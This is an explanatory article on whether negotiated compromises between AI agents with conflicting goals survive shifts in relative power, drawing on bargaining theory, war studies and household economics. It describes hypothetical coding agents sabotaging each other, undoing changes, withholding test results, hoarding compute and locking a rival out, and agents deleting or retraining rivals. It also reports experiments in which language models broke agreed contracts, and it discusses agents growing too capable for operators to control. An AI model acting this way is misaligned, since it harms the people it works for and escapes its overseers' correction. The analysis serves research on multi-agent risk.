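# Stability of negotiated compromises between AI agents when their relative power shifts

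## What a negotiated compromise between AI agents is

A negotiated compromise between AI agents is an agreement in which two or more AI systems with different goals settle on terms that each prefers to a fight. An AI agent here is a system that acts on its own over many steps, for instance to write and test software or to buy supplies for a firm. The agents may divide what they control and keep pursuing separate goals, or they may replace their own goals with a single compromise goal that they pursue jointly. Either way, the terms depend on what each agent could have got without a deal, which depends on how capable each was at the time. AI capabilities change within months, and if one agent's grow faster than the other's, terms that first suited both may stop suiting one of them.

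Agents from rival developers already work side by side. GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes a service that lets a software team give one task to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub and compare the results. Nothing suggests that these agents have conflicting aims, but suppose that training had left agent A wanting above all to keep the company's software reliable, and agent B wanting to add features as fast as possible. Their conflict would be petty. A would undo B's changes, B would withhold test results from A, and each would book more computing time than it needs so that the other has less. Agents working for rival firms would use harsher methods. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention hacking another system to limit its resources and, in the most extreme case, worry about AI in military command. In one experiment they cite, language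 models (AI systems that produce text) ran eight imaginary nation-states and started arms races from neutral starting positions.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly clashing interests that is not Pareto optimal. In such cases, some other outcome would have made one party better off and none worse off. This includes overfishing a shared lake as well as war. Bargaining theory needs a narrower definition, in which conflict is a costly way of forcing an outcome, from blocking another agent's work to open attack.

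### What the two sides save by agreeing

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants. Take the simplest kind. A and B dispute a resource, and each one's utility equals the fraction of it that goes to its goal, so that getting everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If they fight, A wins the whole resource with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each of them 0.1 whoever wins. A's outside option, what it expects to get if it leaves the agreement, is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Together they expect 0.8 from fighting over something worth 1, and the missing 0.2 is the bargaining surplus, what the parties save together by agreeing. Give A any share between 0.5 and 0.7 and both do better than by fighting. (At exactly 0.5 A is indifferent, and at exactly 0.7 B is.)

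*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) built this model for states disputing territory. If A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting does damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B, both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This range is c_A + c_B wide whatever p is, so a change in relative power (how well one agent would do against the other if they stopped cooperating) moves the range up or down without narrowing it. If fighting always wastes something, a deal that both sides prefer always exists, so Fearon asks why anyone fights.

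The model assumes that the resource is divisible, that the parties are not risk-seeking, and that there is a true probability of victory on which they could in principle agree. If A and B each felt certain of winning, each would hold out for 0.9 and no split could satisfy both. Risk aversion makes agreement easier, because a negotiated share avoids the gamble of a fight. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, a textbook chapter, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and identifies power shifts, hidden information and indivisible stakes as factors that can make talks fail.

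The losses from fighting set the range of possible deals, but not which deal the agents reach. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight, so A asks for 0.7 and gets the whole surplus. If B makes the offer instead, A gets 0.5. An even split of the surplus gives A 0.6, which equals its chance of victory only because both would lose the same amount by fighting. If A would lose 0.05 by fighting and B 0.15, the range would run from 0.55 to 0.75, and an even split would give A 0.65 at the same odds because A would lose less than B.

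### Dividing, drawing lots, merging

The simplest kind of compromise is to divide resources. For example, agent A might control 60% of the machines, budget, or territory, and agent B the rest. Both agents keep their own goals and resources, and either can later go back on the deal.

Some things lose their value when divided. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a mailing-list post, imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise, so half the universe is worth nothing to either. In theory, they can avoid this problem by holding a lottery over whose goal to pursue. If A wins the draw with probability 0.6, the agents' expected utilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from a fight. Fearon mentions Mafia families that similarly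 allotted construction contracts by lot and so avoided wars among themselves. But if B loses the draw, it expects more from fighting, which is still worth 0.3, than from keeping the deal, which is now worth 0.

A merger removes that temptation because the original parties no longer exist. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, describes it as building a new AI that optimises a weighted average of the two original utility functions, and giving it all the original AIs' information and assets. The essayist Scott Alexander gave a well-known version, the "values handshake", in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). In his example, humans build an AI to fill the universe with paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda build one to fill it with thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, both can predict who would win a war. Fighting would use up resources and might leave the victor too weak to resist a third party, so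 they rewrite themselves as one successor that holds both values in proportion to their strength, such as 60 to 40 if those are the odds of victory.

Alexander favors this over simply splitting the universe partly because it is more efficient. Suppose one deposit of ore yields 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and another yields 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If each agent takes half of each deposit, they end up with 2 paperclips and 2 thumbtacks. A merged agent that values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4 uses the first deposit for paperclips (0.6 × 3 beats 0.4 × 1) and the second for thumbtacks (0.4 × 3 beats 0.6 × 1), and makes 3 of each. Separate agents could get the same result by trading, but they would have to negotiate an exchange rate and trust each other to deliver.

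### Why a weight is not a share

In a compromise, a party's share is the part of the resources that goes to its goal, while its weight is the number by which its utility is multiplied before the parties' utilities are added up. An agent that maximises this sum with weights of sixty to forty may divide the resources in a completely different ratio.

Suppose all material is alike, and let x be the fraction of it that goes to paperclips. With utilities equal to those fractions, the merged agent maximises

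0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

The sum grows with x all the way, so the agent sets x = 1 and makes no thumbtacks at all. Now it learns a trick that gets twice as many thumbtacks out of the same material. The sum becomes

0.6x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.2x,

and the best x is 0. Everything goes to thumbtacks. The switch comes once thumbtacks are more than one and a half times as easy to make as before, and it needs no change in anyone's strength or values.

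An AI that foresees a share of 0 will not give up an outside option of 0.3. Dai reached the same conclusion from the staples case. The merged AI would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, however slight the difference, so the AI with the poorer prospects would refuse to merge. Dai assumes that both sides know those chances before they merge. If they only think there is a 40% chance that the thumbtack trick exists, the discovery works as a lottery, and the thumbtack AI may well sign.

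Weighted sums remain appealing because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell (2017) restate and generalise in *Servant of Many Masters*. If the parties share the same beliefs, an agent acting for them is Pareto optimal only when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The proof represents every plan the agent could follow as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If the agent may also choose among plans by lottery, the points fill a shape without dents, and every point on its outer edge maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights. In the paperclip case, before the trick, that edge is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A 60/40 division lies on the line, so it is Pareto optimal. But it maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then every other division on the line does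 equally well. No choice of weights singles out the 60/40 division, so the parties would have to write it into the agreement separately.

When returns diminish, weights do translate into shares, but the two usually don't match. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob divide a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and the whole at 30. With weights of 60/40, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.6 × 30 = 18 and splitting it equally scores 20, so they get half each. Any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds gives the same split. Shares match weights if each side's utility is the logarithm of its share, so 60/40 weights would then give a 60/40 split.

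The parties may also hold different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both then prefer a bet, in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, to an even split. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, against 20 from half a cake. Critch and Russell prove that an agent that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot carry out this bet. A Pareto-optimal agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent then observes, so a red cake turns weights of 50/50 into 90/10. This shift is part of the original terms and depends on which party predicted better, not on who would win a fight.

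### Agreements that AI agents make today

Mergers of this kind are hypothetical. In practice, AI agents negotiate contracts and prices with one another, and the current evidence comes from language models doing so. Some of these negotiations are ordinary business. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

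More capable agents seem to get better terms. Anthropic tested this in *Project Deal*, a week-long market among 69 employees in December 2025 in which Claude agents bargained for both buyers and sellers. Stronger models got better deals, and the people with weaker agents did not notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

AI models benefit less reliably from a good outside option than from skill at haggling. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models played a board game in which players give up coloured chips to cross squares. On some boards one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help, so by the bargaining model the dependent player should have had to accept worse terms. But when the models negotiated over which squares to cover for each other,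 with a program enforcing the result, 49% of the contracts on these boards gave both sides the same number of squares. The dependent player's score was 68% higher than without contracts, while the independent player had no significant gain. When the models bargained over points instead, the terms were often lopsided, and on 39% of these boards only one player received any points from the other. The form of a deal can therefore affect how closely its terms follow relative power, at least among these models, which are well behind today's best.

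Current models reach agreements more reliably than they keep them. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate supply contracts, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. They then had each model carry out ready-made contracts with programmed partners that complied as long as the model did. When told to maximise their own utility, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, as customer, typically withheld the last payment once the goods had arrived. When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

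In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered faithfully until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped. This is a small example of the larger problem, since terms worth keeping at the start were not worth keeping later, though the payment schedule caused the change rather than a shift in power. Neither experiment made one agent stronger than the other partway through a contract, and Sajja and Zimmermann did not allow renegotiation.

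### What can become of a compromise

In the earlier example, A and B agreed that A's goal gets a share of 0.6. A then improves faster than B, which makes A the rising agent and B the declining one, and A's chance of winning a fight rises to 0.8. A's outside option has gone up to 0.7 and B's has fallen to 0.1, so both agents now prefer a deal to fighting only if A's share is between 0.7 and 0.9. The agreed share of 0.6 is below that range, even though a fight would waste as much as before.

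Breakdown means the agreement ends in conflict, or the agents never reach an agreement because B sees the shift in power coming. In renegotiation, they agree on new terms because their outside options have changed, and A's share moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. Under lock-in, the terms, or the rule for changing them, stay fixed however relative power changes. In drift, merged agents merge again or hand over to successors, and over many such steps their joint goal moves away from what A and B wanted, though no one intended any of the steps to have that effect.

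## The case that shifting power prevents or destroys a compromise

A compromise may end in conflict because of a shift in power that has yet to happen. An agent that expects to grow weaker will keep the peace only if its rival offers it enough, and part of that offer may have to come later, when the rival will be strong enough to withhold it. This explains the conflict better than outdated terms alone, which the agents could replace with new ones that both prefer to a fight.

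### Why rational parties fight at all

Fearon argues that several popular explanations of war don't show why two states would fight when a deal could leave both better off. Some scholars point out that no world government stops states from fighting, but this doesn't explain why they would prefer a fight to such a deal. Others argue that both sides may expect to gain more from a war than they lose, but a deal could still give each of them more than the war would. The idea of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can, is also incomplete. The rising state would rather avoid a war while it is weak, and the idea doesn't explain why it doesn't offer the declining state enough concessions to prevent the attack.

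Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing. One is private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. He accepts in principle that states might fight over something they cannot divide, but doubts that this causes many wars, since governments can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Two states could raffle an indivisible territory at the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. The lottery between the paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem.

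Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust a truce. Land can cause a similar problem if holding it gives a military advantage. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. In a preventive war, the balance of power shifts for some outside reason, such as faster economic growth in one country.

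### A model with two periods

This time A is the stronger agent and B is catching up. They divide a resource worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8 if it fought now, but only 0.3 if it fought later. Both agents know all of this.

If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

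In the later period, only the second resource is left, so a fight would give A 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and B 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If B sets the terms, it offers A 0.2 and keeps 0.8. Today, B can hand over at most the whole of the first resource, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, which is less than A expects from fighting now, so A fights.

B could make both agents better off than a fight now would by giving A the whole of the first resource and, later, 0.6 of the second. A would end up with 1.6 instead of 1.5, and B with 0.4 instead of 0.3. Any later share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 would also leave both better off. But when the time comes to divide the second resource, B can get 0.6 by fighting and 0.8 by offering A only 0.2, so it has no reason to settle for 0.4. A can work this out in advance, so it can't rely on B's promise.

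The deal would fail even if A bargained harder. If A could set the later terms itself, it could claim only 0.4 of the second resource, because B would fight rather than accept less than 0.6. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to A, which is still less than 1.5.

Now suppose that A's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. A later fight would be worth 0.6 to A, so B has to leave A at least that much, and peace can give A up to 1.6. If B offers 0.95 of the first resource and 0.6 of the second, for example, A gets 1.55, B gets 0.45, and neither would gain by fighting in either period.

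| A's later chance of winning | Most that peace can give A if B sets the later terms | Most that peace can give A if A sets them | What A expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With a fall to 0.5, the outcome depends on which agent has the upper hand in the later talks.

The argument assumes a limit on what B can pay at the start. If B could borrow 0.35 against its later share, it could give A 1.35 at once and 0.2 later, then repay the lender out of its own 0.8. A would get 1.55 in total and have no reason to fight. States can borrow, and *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents evidence from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. An AI agent would need a lender that could still make it repay after it became stronger.

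### How large a shift is too large

Powell generalises this result to any setting that meets four conditions. The parties divide a stream of benefits but cannot bind themselves to future divisions; each can use force to lock in some expected share; using force wastes part of the total; and the share each can lock in changes over time. He shows that the same logic underlies models of coups, civil wars and policymaking, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

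Let V be the value of everything still to be divided. M_A and M_B are what A and B can lock in by fighting now, and M_B′ is what B will be able to lock in next period. B will never settle for less than M_B′ when that period comes, so the most it can credibly offer A today is V − M_B′. A fights if M_A is larger than this. Rearranging gives Powell's condition, without the discount that he applies to later payoffs:

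M_B′ − M_B > V − (M_A + M_B).

The left side is the shift in power and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, B can lock in 0.3 now and 0.6 later, a shift of 0.3. This exceeds the surplus of 2 − (1.5 + 0.3) = 0.2, so the agents fight. If A's chance falls only to 0.7, B can lock in just 0.2 later, which is less than its 0.3 now because the first resource is gone by then. The condition therefore fails.

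The surplus matters because it is all that the two agents gain by not fighting. As B grows stronger, the minimum it will accept later rises, and the most it can promise A falls by the same amount. If the rise is larger than the surplus, B can't promise A as much as A could take by force, so A fights. A smaller rise can also lead to a fight. A fall to 0.5, for example, is a shift of only 0.1, but A still fights if B will set the later terms.

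A compromise can hold through a larger shift in power when fighting would destroy more. In one version of Powell's model, a fight permanently destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the parties value the future almost as highly as the present. They fight if B's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). This limit is about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, and about 43 if it destroys three tenths.

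The speed of a shift matters less to agents that plan far ahead, though Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid. Suppose B gains two points a month for a year and both agents care about the next hundred years. Even if B gave A everything it controls during that year, this would not make up for A's loss of 24 points in every later year. Krainin (2017) finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

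The same condition applies to the gunslingers and the islands. A gunslinger who decides to talk gives the other a chance to draw first, which immediately shifts the odds. With strategic land, the concession itself shifts the odds. Small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds only slightly, because the weaker side can give way step by step. Powell's example of a dangerous concession is a mountain pass or river that greatly shifts the odds as soon as it changes hands. Among AI agents, the most likely counterpart is computing power, which they may want both for their goals and for use against each other.

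### What B promises in a compromise goal

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI. The argument can also be applied to the AI agents themselves, with the rising agent's continued service to the declining agent's goal in place of the later share of territory.

In the earlier example of two coding agents, A wants reliable software and B wants new features. A controls the tests that every change must pass, so B needs its cooperation. They agree to pursue a product that is both reliable and rich in features. B's developer then announces an upgrade that will let B run its own tests. Until the upgrade, B can show good faith by spending all its time on reliability. But A also needs B to keep doing some of this work afterwards, when B no longer depends on A. The upgraded B would gain by doing only enough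 to keep A from obstructing it. If that is too little for A, A does better to act before the upgrade, for instance by locking B out of the code.

If both agents had known about the upgrade when they negotiated, they would never have reached a compromise. If they learn of it later, A breaks an agreement that B has kept.

The agents agree about the odds today and the odds later, so neither has made a mistake and better information would not help them. B does not wish A any harm. It may fully intend to keep its promise when it makes it, but after the upgrade it will compare 0.4 with 0.8 like any other agent that wants features. A wants to avoid the peace that would follow, in which B offers 0.2 and A accepts. Fearon stresses that the declining side isn't afraid of being attacked. In the model, B never attacks A because A will accept that offer.

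Fearon makes a similar argument about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, Russia could have used its strength to push harder in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

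B might be trustworthy if it values keeping promises, but a lack of ill will toward A isn't enough. B gives up 0.4 by leaving A with 0.6 instead of 0.2. If B would lose more than that by breaking its word, either by its own values or through some penalty, A can safely wait. The argument that the compromise breaks down therefore assumes that B has no such motive and that the agents have found no way to make the promise binding.

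The argument also assumes that B will grow stronger whatever the agents do. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, consider states that choose whether to build up their strength. If the rival can see the choice, a state that expects an attack in response will hold back, and peace prevails. War then requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. Today's AI agents have less control over their own strength, because their developers decide when to upgrade them. B might prefer to stay as it is and keep its compromise with A, but have no say in whether it is upgraded.

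### How a fight could solve the problem

In the two-period model, a fight solves the problem because the winner is assumed to take everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end that way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory, with both sides surviving to make a deal. If the two sides can make peace while still unable to trust each other's promises, then the lack of trust can't have caused the war, and it is hard to see what the fighting achieved.

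Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that destruction can itself make peace possible. They model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one and a risk of surprise attack. Suppose two equally strong agents hold 4 units of resources each, and a battle destroys 1 unit of each agent's resources. A surprise attack has a 40% chance of defeating the other side completely, which gives the attacker all 6 remaining units. Otherwise both are left with 3 units. If they then make peace, an attack is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 units on average, more than the 4 the attacker already has. Each agent would therefore attack if it expected the other to hold back, and they end up fighting. In an earlier version of the article, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) prove that dividing the 8 units unequally wouldn't help.

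If both agents survive the battle, they have 3 units each. A surprise attack is now worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so peace holds. The attack is no longer worthwhile because the battle destroyed so much, not because either agent became more honest or learned anything new. Both are worse off than if they had been able to trust each other from the start.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect this to apply more widely, because surprise attacks and unequal growth cause war through the same mechanism. The extension to unequal growth seems less certain, because destroying resources makes a surprise attack less tempting but won't stop B from improving unless the fight also damages whatever B's improvement depends on. For instance, if A destroyed the data for B's upgrade, the two might be able to return to their old agreement.

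AI agents may also be able to settle a conflict more completely than most states can. A defeated state usually survives to make new demands, but an agent does not if its rival deletes it or has it retrained towards another goal. That would make the fight more like the winner-takes-all contest in the two-period model, and more attractive to a declining agent. Backup copies would have the opposite effect, because the declining agent could no longer be sure that winning once was enough.

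### Evidence from wars between states

Shifting power seems to have played a part in many wars. According to *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, the best estimate is that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on how one classifies them. The count includes wars driven by fear of a surprise attack as well as wars driven by fear of long-term decline. It also leaves out every shift in power that passed peacefully, so we can't tell from it how dangerous such shifts are.

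*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, also includes peaceful years. It covers pairs of states between 1816 and 2010 that were close to each other or included a major power. These pairs were more likely to begin a militarised dispute in the year before their relative power shifted, but the difference, though statistically significant, is negligible in practice. The disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

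The small effect is only weak evidence against the theory, because relative power between states rarely changes much in a year. In the chapter's data, the median proportional change in the ratio between two states' capabilities is 0.05. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capabilities, a change of that size would lower A's chance from 0.8 to about 0.79. The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in the two-period model would be a change of 0.89 on the same measure. Powell's condition gives no reason to expect a fight over a single percentage point, so a sample made up mostly of such changes is a weak test of what happens after a large one. AI capabilities can change far more in a year, so the evidence from states is a poor guide to how often AI agents would face the problem.

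Another weakness of the test is that it uses the shift that took place, whereas the theory concerns the shift that leaders expected. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, approximated those expectations with a statistical model of future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory more directly, although a statistical forecast is only a proxy for what leaders believed.

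Experimenters can set the size of a power shift in the laboratory. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a game much like the two-period model, in which the rising player made an offer in each stage and the declining player accepted or fought. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller, and also when the rising player could bind itself to its later offer. These differences were much smaller than the clean break between war and peace that theory predicted. Letting players send messages or meet the same partner repeatedly also reduced fighting. When fighting was very expensive, it almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage.

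People, then, respond to the incentives in the model but don't follow them exactly, and the same may be true of AI agents. The language models in Wyse and colleagues' board game often agreed to cover equal numbers of squares for each other even when one of them could have reached the goal alone. An agent that doesn't make full use of its present strength may not fight to avoid losing it. Training that makes agents better at pursuing their goals could make them behave more as the model predicts, and so make this kind of breakdown more likely.

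Unlike today's AI agents, states also have no authority above them. A and B work for a company whose staff can restore deleted code, overrule either agent or switch both off. If the staff notice in time, they can stop A's attack and hold B to its promise. Fearon's argument applies fully only where nobody can do this, either because the agents belong to rival firms with no authority over both or because they have become too capable for their operators to control.

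## The case that a compromise is renegotiated as power shifts

A compromise can survive a large shift in power if the shift comes in steps small enough for the rising agent to compensate the other agent for each one in turn. Powell, who derived the condition for breakdown, also analysed transitions of power between states in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). His later chapter *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* contains a simple model of how such compensation works.

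### Paying for one step at a time

In each round, A and B divide a new resource. B, the rising agent, makes an offer, and A accepts it or fights. A fight ends the bargaining for good, destroys the current resource and part of every later one, and leaves the rest to the winner. B therefore looks for the smallest share that makes A willing to wait one more round, given that A can still fight next round at worse odds.

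Suppose each resource is worth 1 and both agents value next round's gains at 90% of this round's, so all later resources together are worth 9 today. A fight destroys a fifth of that and leaves 7.2 for the winner. A would win with probability 0.60 now and 0.55 next round. Fighting now is worth 0.60 × 7.2 = 4.32 to A, and the chance to fight next round is worth 0.9 × 0.55 × 7.2 = 3.56. To keep A from fighting now, B has to make up the difference of about 0.76, which it can do because this round's resource is worth 1.

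If A's chance keeps falling by five points a round, the amount B must give A shrinks slightly each round, and B always has enough. After eight rounds, A's chance has fallen to 0.20 without a fight. If it had dropped from 0.60 to 0.20 in a single round, B would have needed to give A about 3 from a resource worth only 1, so A would have fought. Starting from 0.60, the largest one-round fall for which B could compensate A is just under nine points.

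A's share depends on both its current odds of winning a fight and how those odds are going to change. If they stayed at 0.60, B would only have to give A 0.43 a round. B initially gives 0.76 because A is giving up a chance to fight that will be worth less later. A's share falls to about 0.50 over the eight rounds, then drops to 0.14 once its odds settle at 0.20, because B no longer has to compensate A for a coming decline.

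A compromise between more patient agents survives only a slower shift. If they valued next round's gains at 99% of this round's, B could compensate A only for a fall of less than one point a round. The limit also depends on how much there is to share that round. If the resource were only 0.7, B couldn't give A 0.76, and A would fight over a shift it would have accepted in a normal round. Powell finds the same problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of coups, in which the poor govern but cannot give the rich enough in a bad year to keep them from seizing power.

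Under the model, many small upgrades are better for the two coding agents than one big one. If B gains a little testing ability each month, it can compensate A for each gain with reliability work that same month, so A never has to rely on a promise that reaches far beyond the next upgrade.

### Terms that stay put until someone would leave

B recalculates its offer every round in Powell's model. Economists who study long relationships have found that the best arrangement often changes less. Their theory of limited commitment assumes that the parties can't promise never to leave but otherwise keep their agreement.

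*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a contract between a firm and a worker who can both walk away at any time and trade at the going market wage. The worker dislikes uncertain pay and the firm doesn't mind it, so a constant wage would be best. But under a constant wage, the worker will leave if the market wage rises far enough, and the firm will hire someone else if it falls far enough. Around each market wage is a range of contract wages that keeps both in the contract. When the old contract wage lies outside the current range, it changes by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

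Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove a similar rule for two households that help each other through bad years with no court to enforce repayment. Their rule keeps the weight on each household's utility constant for as long as possible. They show that it also covers a model of political compromise by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in which the power to divide a fixed resource passes between two parties at random. Each party's share depends on its past power as well as its present power.

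### One compromise under three regimes

Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1 in each of five rounds. B's outside option changes as the table shows, but the two agents' outside options always sum to 0.9, so conflict would waste 0.1 in every round.

| Round | B's outside option | Shares for B that keep both in | B's share, full commitment | B's share, limited commitment | B's share, fresh bargaining |
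|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Under full commitment, the agents agree on an even split and keep it whatever happens. By round 5, B could get 0.65 on its own, so something has to bind it to the deal.

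Under limited commitment they also start from an even split. B grows stronger in round 2, but it still does better inside the agreement than outside, so the terms don't change. In round 3 B could get 0.55 by leaving, so its share rises to match. B then weakens a little, but A can't win back what it gave up, because A's outside option of 0.40 is below the 0.45 it already receives. In round 5 B's share rises again, to 0.65.

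With fresh bargaining, which economists call no commitment, the agents ignore the old terms and split the surplus of 0.1 equally each round. B's share rises or falls whenever its outside option does. Over the five rounds B gets a total of 2.80, close to the 2.75 it gets under limited commitment, but the agents change the terms four times instead of twice. If they have private information about their strength, each renegotiation gives them another chance to bluff.

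In the example, each agent compares only the current round's share with the current round's outside option. An agent that looks ahead will accept a bad round for the sake of better ones later. Suppose both agents know all five outside options in advance, value every round equally, and cannot come back after leaving. In round 3, B expects 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.70 from leaving. Staying for shares of 0.525, 0.525 and 0.65 would give it the same total, so its share in rounds 3 and 4 only has to rise to 0.525. In round 5 it still needs 0.65, because no later round can make up for a lower share.

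If A looks ahead, it also sees that these terms give it only 2.30 over the five rounds. If it could instead fight in round 1 and fix its share at 0.50 for good, it would get 2.50, so it would fight. B could prevent this by taking 0.40 instead of 0.50 in each of the first two rounds, which would raise A's total to 2.50. As in Powell's model, B has to make concessions early because power will shift toward it later.

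### When the adjustments stop, and when they don't

Parties that are patient enough may not need these adjustments. Ligon and colleagues consider two households that each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in any period. If the households value the next period at more than 96.5% of the present one, they can settle into a fixed division that neither ever wants to leave. Below 85.5%, they can't sustain any insurance. Kocherlakota, in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, proves more generally that if any full-commitment arrangement can hold without enforcement, every efficient arrangement eventually turns into one.

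These results apply to parties whose fortunes rise and fall. A household helps its neighbour this year partly because it may need help next year, and a political party shows restraint because it may lose power. An AI agent that expects to stay ahead has no such reason to be generous. It still gains by avoiding a fight, so it may keep renegotiating peacefully, but the terms will keep shifting in its favour as its outside option improves, without settling.

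B's position has improved by round 2, so something must keep it from asking for more. For this reason, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* that limited commitment still assumes a good deal of commitment. In an open-ended relationship, the threat of retaliation can hold B to the old terms. If both agents know which round is the last, the threat fails, because they will bargain afresh in that round whatever happened before. Neither then has anything to lose by bargaining afresh in the round before that, and so on back to the start. Agents whose developers have announced a date for replacing them could be in this position.

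### Evidence from couples

Married couples face a similar problem, since either partner can leave and a change in one partner's earnings changes what each could expect if they separated. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) tested the three regimes on 39,804 two-earner couples in 15 European countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2019.

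The test measures how working hours respond to an unexpected change in pay. If a rise gives one partner more say, that partner should work less and the other more, once the researchers have allowed for the ordinary effects of wages and wealth. Under full commitment, this effect should not appear. With fresh bargaining, only this year's pay should matter. Under limited commitment, last year's pay should matter too, because the better terms outlast the change that caused them. In the five-round example, B has 0.55 in round 4 under both limited commitment and fresh bargaining, but that share depends on B having been stronger in round 3 only under limited commitment.

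Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and fresh bargaining in 11 of the 15 countries, though in a few only at the 10% significance level. They could not reject limited commitment at the 5% level in any country, and only Greece was borderline. In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, they could not reject any of the three. The bargaining effect was small. In most countries, a 10% change in last year's wage changed this year's hours by at most 1% through bargaining.

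Couples also differ in ways the averages don't show. In American data, Theloudis and colleagues again found limited commitment overall, but many couples behaved as if they were fully committed. Affection, children and shared friends may explain some of their restraint, and two AI agents may have nothing comparable.

Data from three Indian villages raise a similar doubt. Ligon and colleagues found that a model of limited commitment could explain how much a household's consumption changed with its income, but the version that best explained these changes predicted too much inequality. Richer households consumed less than the model implied, and may have chosen not to use all their bargaining strength.

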